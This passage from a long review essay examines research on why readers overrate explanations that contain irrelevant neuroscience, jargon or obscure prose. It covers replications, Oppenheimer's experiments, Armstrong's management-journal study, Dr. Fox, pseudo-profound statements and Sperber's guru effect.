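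These results are relevant to philosophy, where writers can easily cite a brain scan in an argument about free will or moral judgement. Applying them there is an inference, though, because the texts in these experiments explained established findings and did not argue for philosophical conclusions.

### What happened to the brain pictures

For some years the best-known claim in this area was that brain images make research seem more credible. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave people short reports of research, some of them fictional. One report said that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television might improve mathematical ability. People rated the research as more credible when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart, a map of electrical activity on the scalp, or no picture.

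The comparison was not quite fair. In a 2013 review of this research, Farah and Hook pointed out that the conclusion about television depended on the two activities using the same part of the brain. The bar chart showed only the total activation in the temporal lobe. The brain image showed patches of activation that were similar in shape and location, which is better evidence for the conclusion. Readers who found the image more convincing may have been responding to this extra information, as Dragicevic and Jansen suspected of readers of Tal and Wansink's charts.

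Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on McCabe and Castel's result but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten replications, with 1,971 people, of the experiment in which McCabe and Castel had found the largest effect. Participants read a BBC news article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and half of them saw a picture of frontal lobe activity beside it. All participants then rated, on a four-point scale, their agreement that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector.

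In the original experiment, the brain image raised agreement by 0.26 points. In four of the ten replications, it slightly lowered agreement. Michael and colleagues pooled their results with the original data and estimated an increase of 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Farah and Hook ran three experiments with 988 people and found no effect of brain images on how people judged the reasoning.

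By then the original claim had spread and grown. Michael and colleagues quote a medical journal article that called brain images "extremely misleading", and an education journal that said they make scientists and educators more likely to believe statements. McCabe and Castel had not claimed that. Writers also cited the 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues as evidence about images, although its participants never saw one. The critique of that experiment in Discover ended by warning that people have long found results seductive when they confirm what they already think. Many psychologists already worried that brain imaging was taking money and attention from the rest of their field, so they had reason to like this result.

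Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had become more sceptical about neuroscience since 2008. If so, written neuroscience should have lost its appeal too. They tested this by repeating Weisberg and colleagues' original experiment five times, using only bad explanations and 797 people in all. Adding neuroscience raised ratings every time, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. When they pooled these results with the original data, the estimated increase was 0.40 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.57).

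A likely reason for the difference is that the lie detector article was already about brain scans, so the picture added little for readers whom the text had already impressed. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested text and image together in their first experiment, a neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points and a brain image placed below it added another 0.05.

### How large is the effect now?

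Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience made explanations seem slightly better, and chance is very unlikely to explain the effect. Its size varied a great deal between experiments. It was stronger when each person saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, and stronger for text than for images.

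Some of the first difference may only reflect how researchers calculate effect sizes in within-subject designs. Comparison may also contribute, since a reader who sees one explanation with neuroscience and the next without it may notice that something is missing from the second.

Väth and colleagues added two studies of their own. The first took place in a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Each year from 2008, the lecturer gave each biology or biochemistry student a slip of paper with one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge, and the student rated it from −2 to +2. By 2022, 887 students had taken part, excluding the two years of online teaching during the pandemic. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised that of the bad one only slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07.

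Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about early experiments with a few dozen people in each group. The result also covers only one explanation of one finding, and Väth and colleagues did not fit a statistical model to it.

Their second study was online, and they preregistered its design and predictions. They hoped for 1,000 participants but got 430, who each rated explanations of four findings. Participants rated good explanations higher than bad ones, but the averages were only 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3. Average ratings also differed among the 18 findings by about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. The result of an experiment that uses only four of the 18, as Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins's did, may therefore depend partly on which four the researchers chose.

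### Does expertise protect people?

In the online study, the effect of irrelevant neuroscience depended strongly on what people knew. Väth and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on one of six levels. Their statistical model estimates the odds that a person will give a rating above any particular point on the scale, and the coefficients they report are enough to work out how neuroscience changes those odds at each level:

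| Level of expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating, with neuroscience compared to without |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a real one also doubled the odds. For people with a high school diploma, an irrelevant remark about the brain helped about as much as a real explanation. Science graduates hardly reacted to the remark, and neuroscientists marked the explanation down for it. The numbers in the table fall smoothly because the model treats the six levels as equal steps, so the values for each level are less certain than the overall trend.

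Väth and colleagues predicted that expertise would help people tell good explanations from bad ones, but found no clear sign of this. The experts had learned to disregard irrelevant neuroscience, but some with years in academic neuroscience still gave two or three points to "explanations" that only restated the finding. Experts did better in an earlier study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, rating good explanations at 1.53 on average and bad ones at −0.66, though their ratings also varied widely.

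Reasoning ability seems to offer little protection against the appeal of neuroscience language. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least some of these tests were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But apart from one weak correlation among many, they were about as susceptible to the neuroscience language as everyone else. Taking a course in physiological psychology made no difference to students' susceptibility.

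Readers who can spot a circular argument can still give credit for irrelevant technical language from a field they don't know well. Philosophers are trained to spot circular arguments, but none of these experiments singled them out, so the results don't show whether they resist irrelevant terms borrowed from neuroscience or another specialism. The evidence suggests that knowledge of the field the terms come from is what helps.

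### Jargon in general

Neuroscience explanations usually contain technical terms, so jargon could be the reason they seem better. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this with 170 people. Half read explanations that mentioned the brain in simple words, such as "brain scans" and "visual area". The other half read the same explanations with terms like "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The two versions got practically the same ratings, averaging about 0.3, while comparable explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03.

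This suggests that any mention of the brain is enough to make an explanation seem better. The comparison between plain and technical wording is sound, because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random. The comparison with explanations that contain no neuroscience is weaker, because they reused the ratings for those from their first study. With about 85 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit from the technical terms.

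Cruz and Lombrozo reached a different conclusion in nine experiments on jargon, in which lay people judged explanations from several areas of science. Jargon made the explanations harder to understand, but it also made them more satisfying, mainly when they were otherwise incomplete, like the one about crushed candy. Readers seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar words supplied the missing cause.

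The two results fit together if jargon works by seeming to supply a missing cause. Saying in plain words that a brain area is responsible already seems to give a cause, so replacing "visual area" with "parietal lobe" adds nothing. Without the charged leptons, the candy explanation has nothing that looks like a cause. If jargon does work this way, it should do little for a good explanation, which already gives a cause, and may even harm it by making it less clear.

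An experiment on vaccines fits this prediction. Silas and colleagues (2021), in *The seductive allure of technical language*, gave people good or circular explanations of how vaccination works, with or without needless technical language. The technical language raised ratings of the circular explanations and lowered ratings of the good ones. People who rated an explanation more highly were also more willing to be vaccinated. Väth and colleagues repeat the worry that misinformation could use technical language to make nonsense believable. More encouragingly, people with a sound explanation do better to state it plainly.

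Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people overrated poor explanations with jargon less when they had first tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. These people also judged more accurately how well they could explain it. Trying to explain something probably shows people which part they can't explain, so they notice when a technical term doesn't explain it either. A philosophy referee who tries to restate an argument in their own words does something similar, although nobody seems to have tested whether this makes referees' scores more accurate.

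### Satisfied but not persuaded

Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis found that irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect on how satisfying people found an explanation, or how well they thought they understood it, than on how convincing they found it or what verdict they thought a jury should reach. Nobody predicted this difference, so it needs more confirmation than the effect itself, but there are good reasons why the two kinds of judgement would differ.

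The experiments on satisfaction assume that the finding is true. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told their students that all the findings came from solid, replicable research, and asked them only to judge the explanations. A student could rate the frontal lobe sentence highly without changing any belief about how the curse of knowledge works. Michael and colleagues asked about a claim that might be false, that brain scans can detect lies. Readers could draw on their own views about lie detectors, and in five of the ten experiments the article quoted experts who disagreed. A juror has even more to consider, including the rest of the evidence. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that studies of brain images and jurors have given mixed results.

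Feeling that one understands something is also a poor guide to whether one does. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people prefer explanations that give nature a purpose, include more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon, whether or not those explanations are accurate. Mentioning an irrelevant brain area similarly gives readers a name and an apparent cause, which can be enough to stop them from asking further questions. Readers have more reason to ask such questions when they must act on the explanation, for example by voting to convict someone.

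Part of the difference could still come from how the experiments were designed. The replications by Michael and colleagues used a picture, showed each person only one version and asked about a belief. In the meta-analysis, all three choices are associated with weaker effects, so we can't tell which one was responsible for the null result. Asking the same readers of the same text both whether it satisfied them and whether they believed it would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the design.

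The distinction between finding an argument satisfying and being convinced by it matters for philosophy because a referee's report is closer to a satisfaction rating than to a verdict on the conclusion. Referees regularly recommend papers whose conclusions they reject, and Cooper and colleagues likewise asked their raters to score arguments regardless of whether they accepted the conclusions. If irrelevant technical material mostly affects how good an argument seems, a referee could overrate a paper while remaining unconvinced by it.

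## Do readers rate obscure prose above clear prose?

When experimenters make a text's prose harder to read without changing its content, most readers rate it lower. The main exception is an old study in which management professors gave their lowest marks to the plainest versions of research papers. The study matters here because most of those professors had also worked as referees.

An irrelevant remark about the brain gives readers something extra to be impressed by, whereas harder prose only makes the same claims more difficult to understand. According to a well-developed psychological theory, that difficulty should lower ratings.

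### Why easy reading should win

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. It depends on both the text (short words, clear print, familiar claims) and what the reader already knows. People notice how easy reading feels but often not why, and they let the feeling influence unrelated judgements. In an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to believe a trivia claim printed in a clearly legible colour, such as dark blue on white, than the same claim in yellow on white.

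Ease of reading is a reasonable, if crude, sign of a good argument, because familiar material is easier to process than new material, and coherent material is easier than material that contradicts itself (Schwarz, 2018). Ease misleads readers when it has some other source, such as the typeface.

The theory of processing fluency predicts that if two essays make the same claims but one uses longer words, readers will find that one harder to read, blame the essay or its author, and rate it lower. Critics of academic prose fear the opposite, that obscure writing earns higher ratings.

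But the prediction depends on what readers think the difficulty means. In *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do* (Song and Schwarz, 2010), people who read a recipe in a hard-to-read font assumed the dish needed more skill. Readers who believe serious thought is hard to follow could likewise take difficulty as a sign of serious thought. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) review this research and argue that the effect of fluency depends on what readers expect, what they believe about ease and effort, and what they want to know or believe.

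### Needlessly long words

The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two thirds said they used a thesaurus for this. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports five experiments that tested whether the tactic works.

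| Experiment | Students | Text | Rating | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | Application essays, with the original words or the longest synonyms | Confidence in admitting the applicant (−7 to 7) | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 39 | Two translations of Descartes, attributed to him | Author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | (same 39) | The same translations, anonymous | Author's intelligence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
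| 3 | 85 | Sociology dissertation abstract, simplified or original | Author's intelligence | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 51 | Application essay in Times New Roman or an ornate italic | Author's intelligence | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 27 | Application essay, printed normally or with the toner running out | Author's intelligence | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the first experiment, Oppenheimer took personal statements by applicants to graduate programmes in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus that fitted the sense. Statements in which he replaced only every third such word had an average rating of −0.17, between the averages for the original and fully altered versions. Longer words did not help weak essays more than strong ones.

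Using a thesaurus this mechanically may produce bad English, and readers might have objected to that rather than to the long words. So in the third experiment Oppenheimer picked the one of 25 dissertation abstracts with the largest share of long words and replaced those words with short synonyms just as mechanically. Ratings of the author's intelligence went up, though they should have gone down if mechanical substitution had been the problem.

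In the second experiment, the students read the opening paragraph of Descartes's fourth *Meditation* in one of two published English translations, and Oppenheimer told half of them who had written it. The simpler translation scored higher than the harder one, by 0.9 points with Descartes's name and 0.7 without it. His name had about twice as large an effect as the wording, adding 1.8 points to the simpler translation and 1.6 to the harder one.

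About ten students read each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two gains. Oppenheimer also notes that one translator may have been more skilful. The students rated how intelligent the author seemed rather than the quality of his argument, and someone could think Descartes brilliant but his argument bad.

Individually, these results are weak. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Oppenheimer reports significant effects of complexity in the first two experiments, but his test statistics give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The third result is almost exactly at the threshold, and the fourth is below it only because he tested for a difference in one direction. The four results are stronger evidence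 together because they all point the same way, but Oppenheimer overstates that evidence when he calls the effect "extremely robust".

In the fifth experiment the effect reversed. Students who read an essay left faint and streaky by a printer low on toner thought its author more intelligent and were more willing to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer had predicted this, arguing that people who can see an irrelevant cause of difficulty try to correct for it and correct too much. The differences were large, but the experiment had only 27 students, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

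Stanford students can understand most long words if they make the effort. Oppenheimer warns that experts might react differently to simplified writing. They read their field's jargon fluently and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

### Lawyers and economists

Legal language is a good test of whether experts prefer obscure prose, because lawyers read and write it every day. In *Even lawyers do not like legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) gave American lawyers contract passages with the same legal content, written either in the usual legal style or plainly. Like lay readers, the lawyers understood and remembered the plain versions better. They also rated them higher for overall quality and appropriateness of style, thought clients would be more likely to sign them, and considered them just as enforceable.

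That last rating helps show whether a simplified contract still works. A lawyer who suspected that the plain wording had lost some legal content should have doubted that a court would enforce the contract.

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) asked 30 economists to judge economics papers by PhD students. Each economist read five papers as the students had written them and five different papers that language editors had revised. The economists rated the edited papers as better, were more likely to accept them for a conference, and thought them more likely to appear in a good journal.

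This is the best evidence on whether clear writing helps with referees, because the raters were qualified, the papers were real and the question was close to the one referees have to answer. But the study compares ordinary student prose with an edited version, and clumsy writing differs from the dense, confident style that critics have in mind. Editing may also bring out points that the original wording hid, so the economists may have been giving fair credit for content rather than showing bias.

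### The management professors

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School reported the main evidence that readers rate obscure prose higher in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980). He had collected several stories about bad writing being rewarded. In one, a journal quickly rejected a paper that its author had rewritten many times for clarity, then accepted her first draft. But when he asked eight members of two professional societies in his field whether clear writing helps a paper get published, all said yes.

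Armstrong first compared the prestige of ten management journals with how hard they were to read. Twenty academics, mostly from his own university, ranked or rated the journals. He measured difficulty with existing scores on the Flesch test, a formula based on sentence and word length. The harder journals tended to have more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. *Administrative Science Quarterly* was both the hardest and the most prestigious, and *Supervisory Management* was the easiest and the least prestigious.

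Those two journals account for most of the pattern. Without them, Armstrong's figures give a correlation of only about 0.2. *Harvard Business Review* ranked second for prestige but was slightly easier to read than *Business Horizons*, which ranked eighth. As Armstrong recognised, a journal for researchers also covers different material from a magazine for supervisors.

He therefore ran an experiment that kept the content the same. He took the concluding sections of four published papers, one of them his own, and made an easy version of each by cutting unnecessary words, using simpler ones and splitting long sentences. For two of the papers he also reversed these rules to make a difficult version. Thirty-two management professors at three universities read one version of each passage, without being told the author or journal, and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

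| Source of passage | Easy | Original | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

(The published table has 46 for the last original, presumably a misprint for 4.6.)

The professors rated the easy versions lowest every time, and the difference was statistically significant. Armstrong concluded that less readable articles impress academics. However, in both cases where he made a passage harder than the original, its rating fell slightly. A plausible explanation is that the professors disliked prose simpler than they were used to but gave no extra credit for harder prose.

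Armstrong measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

G = 0.4 × (S + W)

S is the average number of words in a sentence and W is the percentage of words with three or more syllables. The originals scored between 14 and 17, and the difficult versions about 21. The easy versions scored between 7.6 and 10.2, which Armstrong says was much easier than the easiest journals, so they may no longer have looked like research papers. He also wrote these versions himself, and in cutting adjectives and adverbs he may have removed qualifications that a referee would want.

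The formula is also a poor measure of obscurity, because it scores the length of words and sentences, and readers can understand long ones and be baffled by short ones. For example, the argument that lying is wrong because it uses the listener as a tool scores about 19 in its jargon version ("Mendacity instrumentalises the addressee..."). The obscure version ("what was a someone has become a by-which") scores about 7, which would make it easier to read than most of Armstrong's easy passages.

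Armstrong claimed only modest support for his hypothesis because his study used so few professors and passages. Hartley, Trueman and Meadows later examined whether hard-to-read writing gives scientists prestige, and concluded that the evidence was not strong. Armstrong replied in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* (1999) with suggestions for further research. The economists' preference for edited papers now counts against his hypothesis, since it comes from a similar number of academics reading whole papers.

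### Doctor Fox

Armstrong named his hypothesis after a 1973 hoax. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him the name Dr. Fox and an impressive invented biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions, invented words, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated subjects. Three audiences heard or watched it, 55 people in all, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. None of them noticed that it was nonsense, and on a questionnaire they described it as clear and stimulating.

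The lecture's audiences called it *clear*, though people often cite it as proof that obscurity impresses. The hoax also included no comparison with a sensible lecture by the same actor, or with a dull delivery of the same nonsense. It suggests that charm and credentials can hide a lack of content, not that people value what they can't follow.

In a later experiment that Discover described, 207 students saw lectures that varied separately in how much material they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then took a 26-question test. The students' ratings reflected how much a lecture covered only when the delivery was dull. But students who saw the seductive lectures also scored higher on the test, so the lively style seems to have helped them learn.

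In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad showed the original film to new groups of students to test whether the positive ratings came from a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, ignorance of the subject or the speaker's supposed status as a world authority. Every group gave the lecture good ratings. Peer and Babad also added a direct question about learning, and the students answered that they had enjoyed the lecture but didn't believe they had learned anything from it.

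FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture* records the outcome as mixed, which seems fair. The headline of a 2014 Education Week news report, *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, overstated the result. Someone who says they learned nothing may think the lecture was empty, or may think it was over their head. In the second case, they haven't spotted the nonsense and could still leave with a high opinion of Dr. Fox, as we would expect from Sperber's guru effect.

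### Sentences that mean nothing

The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, with Cheyne and other colleagues, studied words alone, without an actor or credentials, in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015). They used pseudo-profound statements, which are grammatical sentences built to sound deep without having a clear meaning. The statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", came from two websites that string buzzwords together at random. One of the sites uses words from the Twitter feed of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on alternative medicine.

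Participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). In later studies, participants also rated typical motivational quotations ("A wet person does not fear the rain"), mundane truths ("Newborn babies require constant attention") and real tweets by Chopra that the researchers had picked for their vagueness.

| Study | People | Random buzzwords | Chopra's tweets | Motivational quotations | Mundane truths |
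|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | 279 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| 2 (online) | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | – | – |
| 3 (online) | 114 | 2.72 (with tweets) | (included) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 (online) | 232 | 2.29 | – | 3.13 | – |

On average, people rated random buzzwords between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. In the first study, only 18% of students gave them an average below 2. People who did better on reasoning problems tended to give them lower ratings, and the correlations were mostly between −0.2 and −0.35.

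These ratings are probably somewhat inflated. Four of the five options on the scale rate the sentence as profound to some degree. The instructions also asked participants to think about what each sentence might mean, which encouraged them to find a meaning. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people in a psychology study naturally assume the sentences they are shown have a point.

People rated the plain quotations above the buzzword sentences both times, by 0.33 points in the third study and 0.84 in the fourth. They found a plainly worded sentence that seemed meaningful deeper than one whose meaning they couldn't find. The buzzword sentences scored higher than only the mundane truths, such as a remark about newborn babies, which nobody would expect to seem profound however they were phrased. Unlike Oppenheimer's experiment, these studies can't keep content fixed, because a random sentence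 has no content to put into plainer words.

In four further experiments, pseudo-profound statements received lower ratings overall when printed in a difficult font than in an easy one. This is more likely because readers found the statements less appealing than because they read more carefully and noticed the emptiness. Pooled results from 17 experiments give little sign that difficult fonts make people reason more carefully.

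### What readers expect

In experiments on needless words, contracts, student papers and nonsense in ugly fonts, difficulty lowered ratings. Armstrong's professors, and to some extent the people who admired the buzzwords, seem to be exceptions. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results, but researchers have tested only some of them.

How readers judge hard-to-read prose depends partly on what they expect of that kind of text. Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson tested this in three studies published in 2011, whose abstract is reproduced in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013). They made the same writing feel harder to read by changing the font and by using facial feedback, in which a person's own expression affects how much effort a task seems to take. Participants rated the hard-to-read text higher when they believed its source was meant to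 inform rather than entertain. Galak and Nelson attribute this to people expecting informative writing to be demanding, so that easy text can seem lower in quality.

That would explain why Armstrong's professors marked down conclusions written much more simply than those of most academic papers. But the result, as summarised, compares two sources for the same difficult text, so it doesn't show that difficult text from an informative source did better than easy text from that source. The difficulty also came from fonts and faces, so applying the result to convoluted sentences is an inference. Lawyers surely expect legalese in contracts and still preferred plain English, which is a problem for a simple version of this explanation. Perhaps they had read enough contracts to know that the difficulty was unnecessary.

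### Whether the text could have been plainer

Whether readers can tell that a text is needlessly difficult may matter more than what they expect of it. Oppenheimer mentions the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that readers assume writers are avoiding obscurity. Readers may therefore conclude that a difficult text has difficult ideas, but only if they can't tell that a simpler version was possible. Most readers can see that saying you want to study novels doesn't require ten-syllable words, but those who know no physics can't tell whether an explanation of crushed candy needs to mention charged leptons. Cruz and Lombrozo found that lay readers did give credit for mentioning them.

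There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The toner experiment shows that readers can react to the source of a difficulty, but that source was a printer, not the prose. No experiment covered here varied whether readers knew that a plainer version of the text existed. A simple test would show half the participants a plain summary before they rate the difficult text. If the explanation is right, the summary should lower their ratings.

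It would also predict differences between fields. Readers who can restate an argument for themselves should mark down needless difficulty more than readers who can't. The economists and lawyers fit the prediction for readers who can. The prediction for readers who can't is conjecture, although it resembles the finding that people who knew neuroscience were less swayed by irrelevant neuroscience.

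### Who wrote it

Experiments on an author's reputation have mostly tested whether it raises ratings in general. Descartes's name did so in Oppenheimer's experiment, and Pennycook and colleagues cite a study in which people thought better of poems attributed to prestigious poets. A stronger claim is that famous authors gain from obscure writing that would harm unknown ones. Of the experiments covered here, only Oppenheimer's could have detected this, and it found no sign of it. The harder translation lowered Descartes's ratings slightly more when the students knew who he was.

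But ten students per group is too few to settle the matter, and the harder translation was still fairly readable. A passage that readers couldn't understand at all would better test whether they blame a famous author or themselves.

### What the rating is about

The studies asked for different ratings. Pennycook's participants judged profundity, Armstrong's professors judged the competence of the research, Oppenheimer's students judged intelligence, and the lawyers and economists judged quality. The same passage could easily rate high on one of these and low on another. A reader might find a passage deep because its meaning is unclear, and still think it badly written and its author muddled.

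Only Peer and Babad asked the same people for two relevant ratings of the same performance, and those people reported high enjoyment but little learning. None of the other experiments asked readers to rate plain and obscure versions of one text for depth, quality and agreement. So it's a guess that obscurity raises ratings of depth and lowers ratings of quality, and the closest thing to a test, the comparison between buzzwords and plain quotations, points the other way.

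Agreement is the least studied of the three. If trivia statements seem truer when they are easier to read, obscure prose should make readers *less* likely to accept a conclusion, even if they admire the author more. On the other hand, readers can't easily disagree with a claim they can't identify, and they may withhold objections they would have made to a plainer text.

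## Why would readers defer to what they cannot follow?

Most readers mark a text down when it is needlessly hard to read, yet they sometimes admire one they can't follow. Sperber tries to explain this in his account of the guru effect. He accepts that obscurity normally counts as a flaw, but argues that readers stop treating it as one when they already look up to the author. His paper is an argument about how people interpret and trust one another and reports no experiment, so the evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

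### From trust to reputation

Sperber draws on a theory of communication he developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. According to the theory, anyone who speaks to us asks for our attention, and so implies that understanding them will be worth the effort. We rely on this constantly. If a friend answers an invitation to go swimming with "I've just washed my hair", we assume she had a reason to say it and work out that she means no.

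Readers do the same with difficult writing, and how hard they look for a meaning depends on who wrote it. The obscure version of the argument about lying contains the line "what was a someone has become a by-which". A teacher who found it in a student's essay would probably assume the student was confused and ask for a rewrite. If a celebrated philosopher had written it, most readers would assume that there was a good reason for the strange wording and that the meaning was worth finding, so they would think well of the idea before they knew what it was.

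Some readers of an obscure philosophical text will look for its meaning and not find it. They trust the author more than their own grasp of philosophy, so they decide that the idea is beyond them rather than that the text has no meaning, and they think no less of the author.

Sperber argues that when many people read this way, a "runaway phenomenon of overappreciation" may follow. One reader tells a friend that a book is profound. The friend, who hasn't read it, now has a reason to think so too, and when she repeats it, she gives someone else a reason. The author's reputation can keep growing even though nobody has learned anything new about the book.

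Sperber doesn't think this makes readers very gullible. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms that guard them against misinformation. One precaution is to compare a claim with what we already believe, but that works only if we know what the claim is. The paper's example is a saying of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, "There is no such thing as a sexual relationship". Anyone who took it literally would reject it, and would then have to doubt Lacan. His admirers avoid this by leaving the interpretation to Lacan or his approved interpreters, and they accept as true a sentence they only half understand.

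All this assumes that the author is already a guru. A LessWrong essay, *The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, makes the bolder claim that unintelligible language can win trust by itself. People know that many others are cleverer or more expert than they are, so they look for signs of who these might be, such as qualifications, confidence and sophisticated language, and a bluffer can fake the language. The bluff may work on readers who have no way to check, but it did not work on Stanford students, who thought less of applicants whose essays were full of thesaurus words. That makes Sperber's narrower claim, in which the reputation comes first, easier to believe.

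### Why readers keep searching

Sperber's account explains why a reader would start looking for a hidden meaning better than it explains why someone would keep looking for years. Buekens and Boudry (2014), in *The Dark Side of the Loon*, address the second question, using Lacan's followers as their example. They distinguish obscurantism from bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshit can be clear, but we can't tell what an obscurantist is claiming. We suspect that he may be dazzling us on purpose, although Buekens and Boudry allow that he may have fooled himself as well.

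They trace the problem to a good habit that philosophers call the principle of charity. When somebody seems to say something absurd, we assume that we have misunderstood and look for a more sensible reading. Normally, we can still disagree once we have worked out what the person means. But Lacan's readers can make sense of his sentences only by assuming that they contain a deep truth and asking what it could be, so by the time they have a meaning, they have already accepted it.

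New terms make this worse. People normally learn an unfamiliar word by assuming that the sentence it appears in is true and working out what the word would have to mean. This works when the other words are familiar, but Lacan's writing has so many undefined terms that almost any meaning will fit. Buekens and Boudry list interpretations of his term "the Other" that include society, the law, the mother, the psychoanalyst, one's own body, language and the simulated world in *The Matrix*. Readers fill the gaps with their own ideas about the unconscious, then feel that they have learned those ideas from Lacan.

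Some of Lacan's interpreters also use his own theory to defend his obscurity. Lacan held that the unconscious is structured like a language and that meaning always escapes us, so they say his difficult style imitates the unconscious, as a dream does, and that a clear summary would falsify it. Only someone who already accepts the theory has a reason to accept this defence. When a critic asks for plain definitions, followers take the request as proof that he hasn't understood. Buekens and Boudry compare this to a conspiracy theorist who treats evidence against the conspiracy as proof of how cunning the conspirators are.

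Buekens and Boudry use loss aversion and the sunk cost fallacy to explain why readers don't eventually give up. Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike losing 100 euros more than one likes gaining 100 euros. The sunk cost fallacy leads people to sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, although the money is gone either way. Similarly, someone who has spent years on Lacan may keep reading him to avoid admitting that the years were wasted.

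The cognitive scientist Jim Davies offers a related explanation in an article that eSkeptic (2014) reprinted. He starts from effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. Psychologists usually explain this as a way of reducing discomfort, since people would feel foolish if they had suffered for something worthless. Davies cites an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959), in which women students applied to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read embarrassing passages aloud, while others had a mild test or none. All of them then heard a deliberately dull recording of the group, and the women who had read the embarrassing passages liked it more than the others did.

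Davies suggests that the same applies to ideas, so a meaning we have struggled to find seems more valuable than the same meaning stated plainly. He adds other reasons why readers might like what they find in an obscure text. Solving a puzzle is enjoyable, and people prefer and better remember ideas they came up with themselves. When a text has several possible readings, they will probably choose the one they already agree with, and then think the author clever for sharing their view.

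He also explains why this shouldn't apply to ordinary jargon. He quotes a biology abstract about how proteins act on DNA and a passage by the theorist Julia Kristeva about "abjection", which he finds slightly easier to make sense of. But if he learned the biologists' vocabulary, the abstract would have a fairly definite meaning. He already knows nearly all of Kristeva's words, and her passage still supports several interpretations, so readers have to invent a meaning for it.

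Nobody has tested most of this on obscure writing. The evidence for loss aversion and sunk costs comes largely from choices about money, and Davies calls part of his account conjecture. Buekens and Boudry ask how many introductions to Lacan contain a critical section. But people who decide after fifty pages that an author has nothing to say rarely go on to write an introduction to him, so these books would be mostly favourable even if effort had no effect on anyone's judgement.

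An experimenter could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who has to work hard. One group would get an obscure passage and an hour to write down what it means, and another would get the same passage with the meaning supplied. If effort justification is right, the first group should rate the idea higher, even when both groups end up with the same idea. The theory is at least consistent with the finding that difficulty lowers ratings, because Oppenheimer's students read a short text they had no stake in and had no effort to justify. It predicts higher ratings only from people who keep working at a passage until they find a meaning in it.

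### Obscurity as protection

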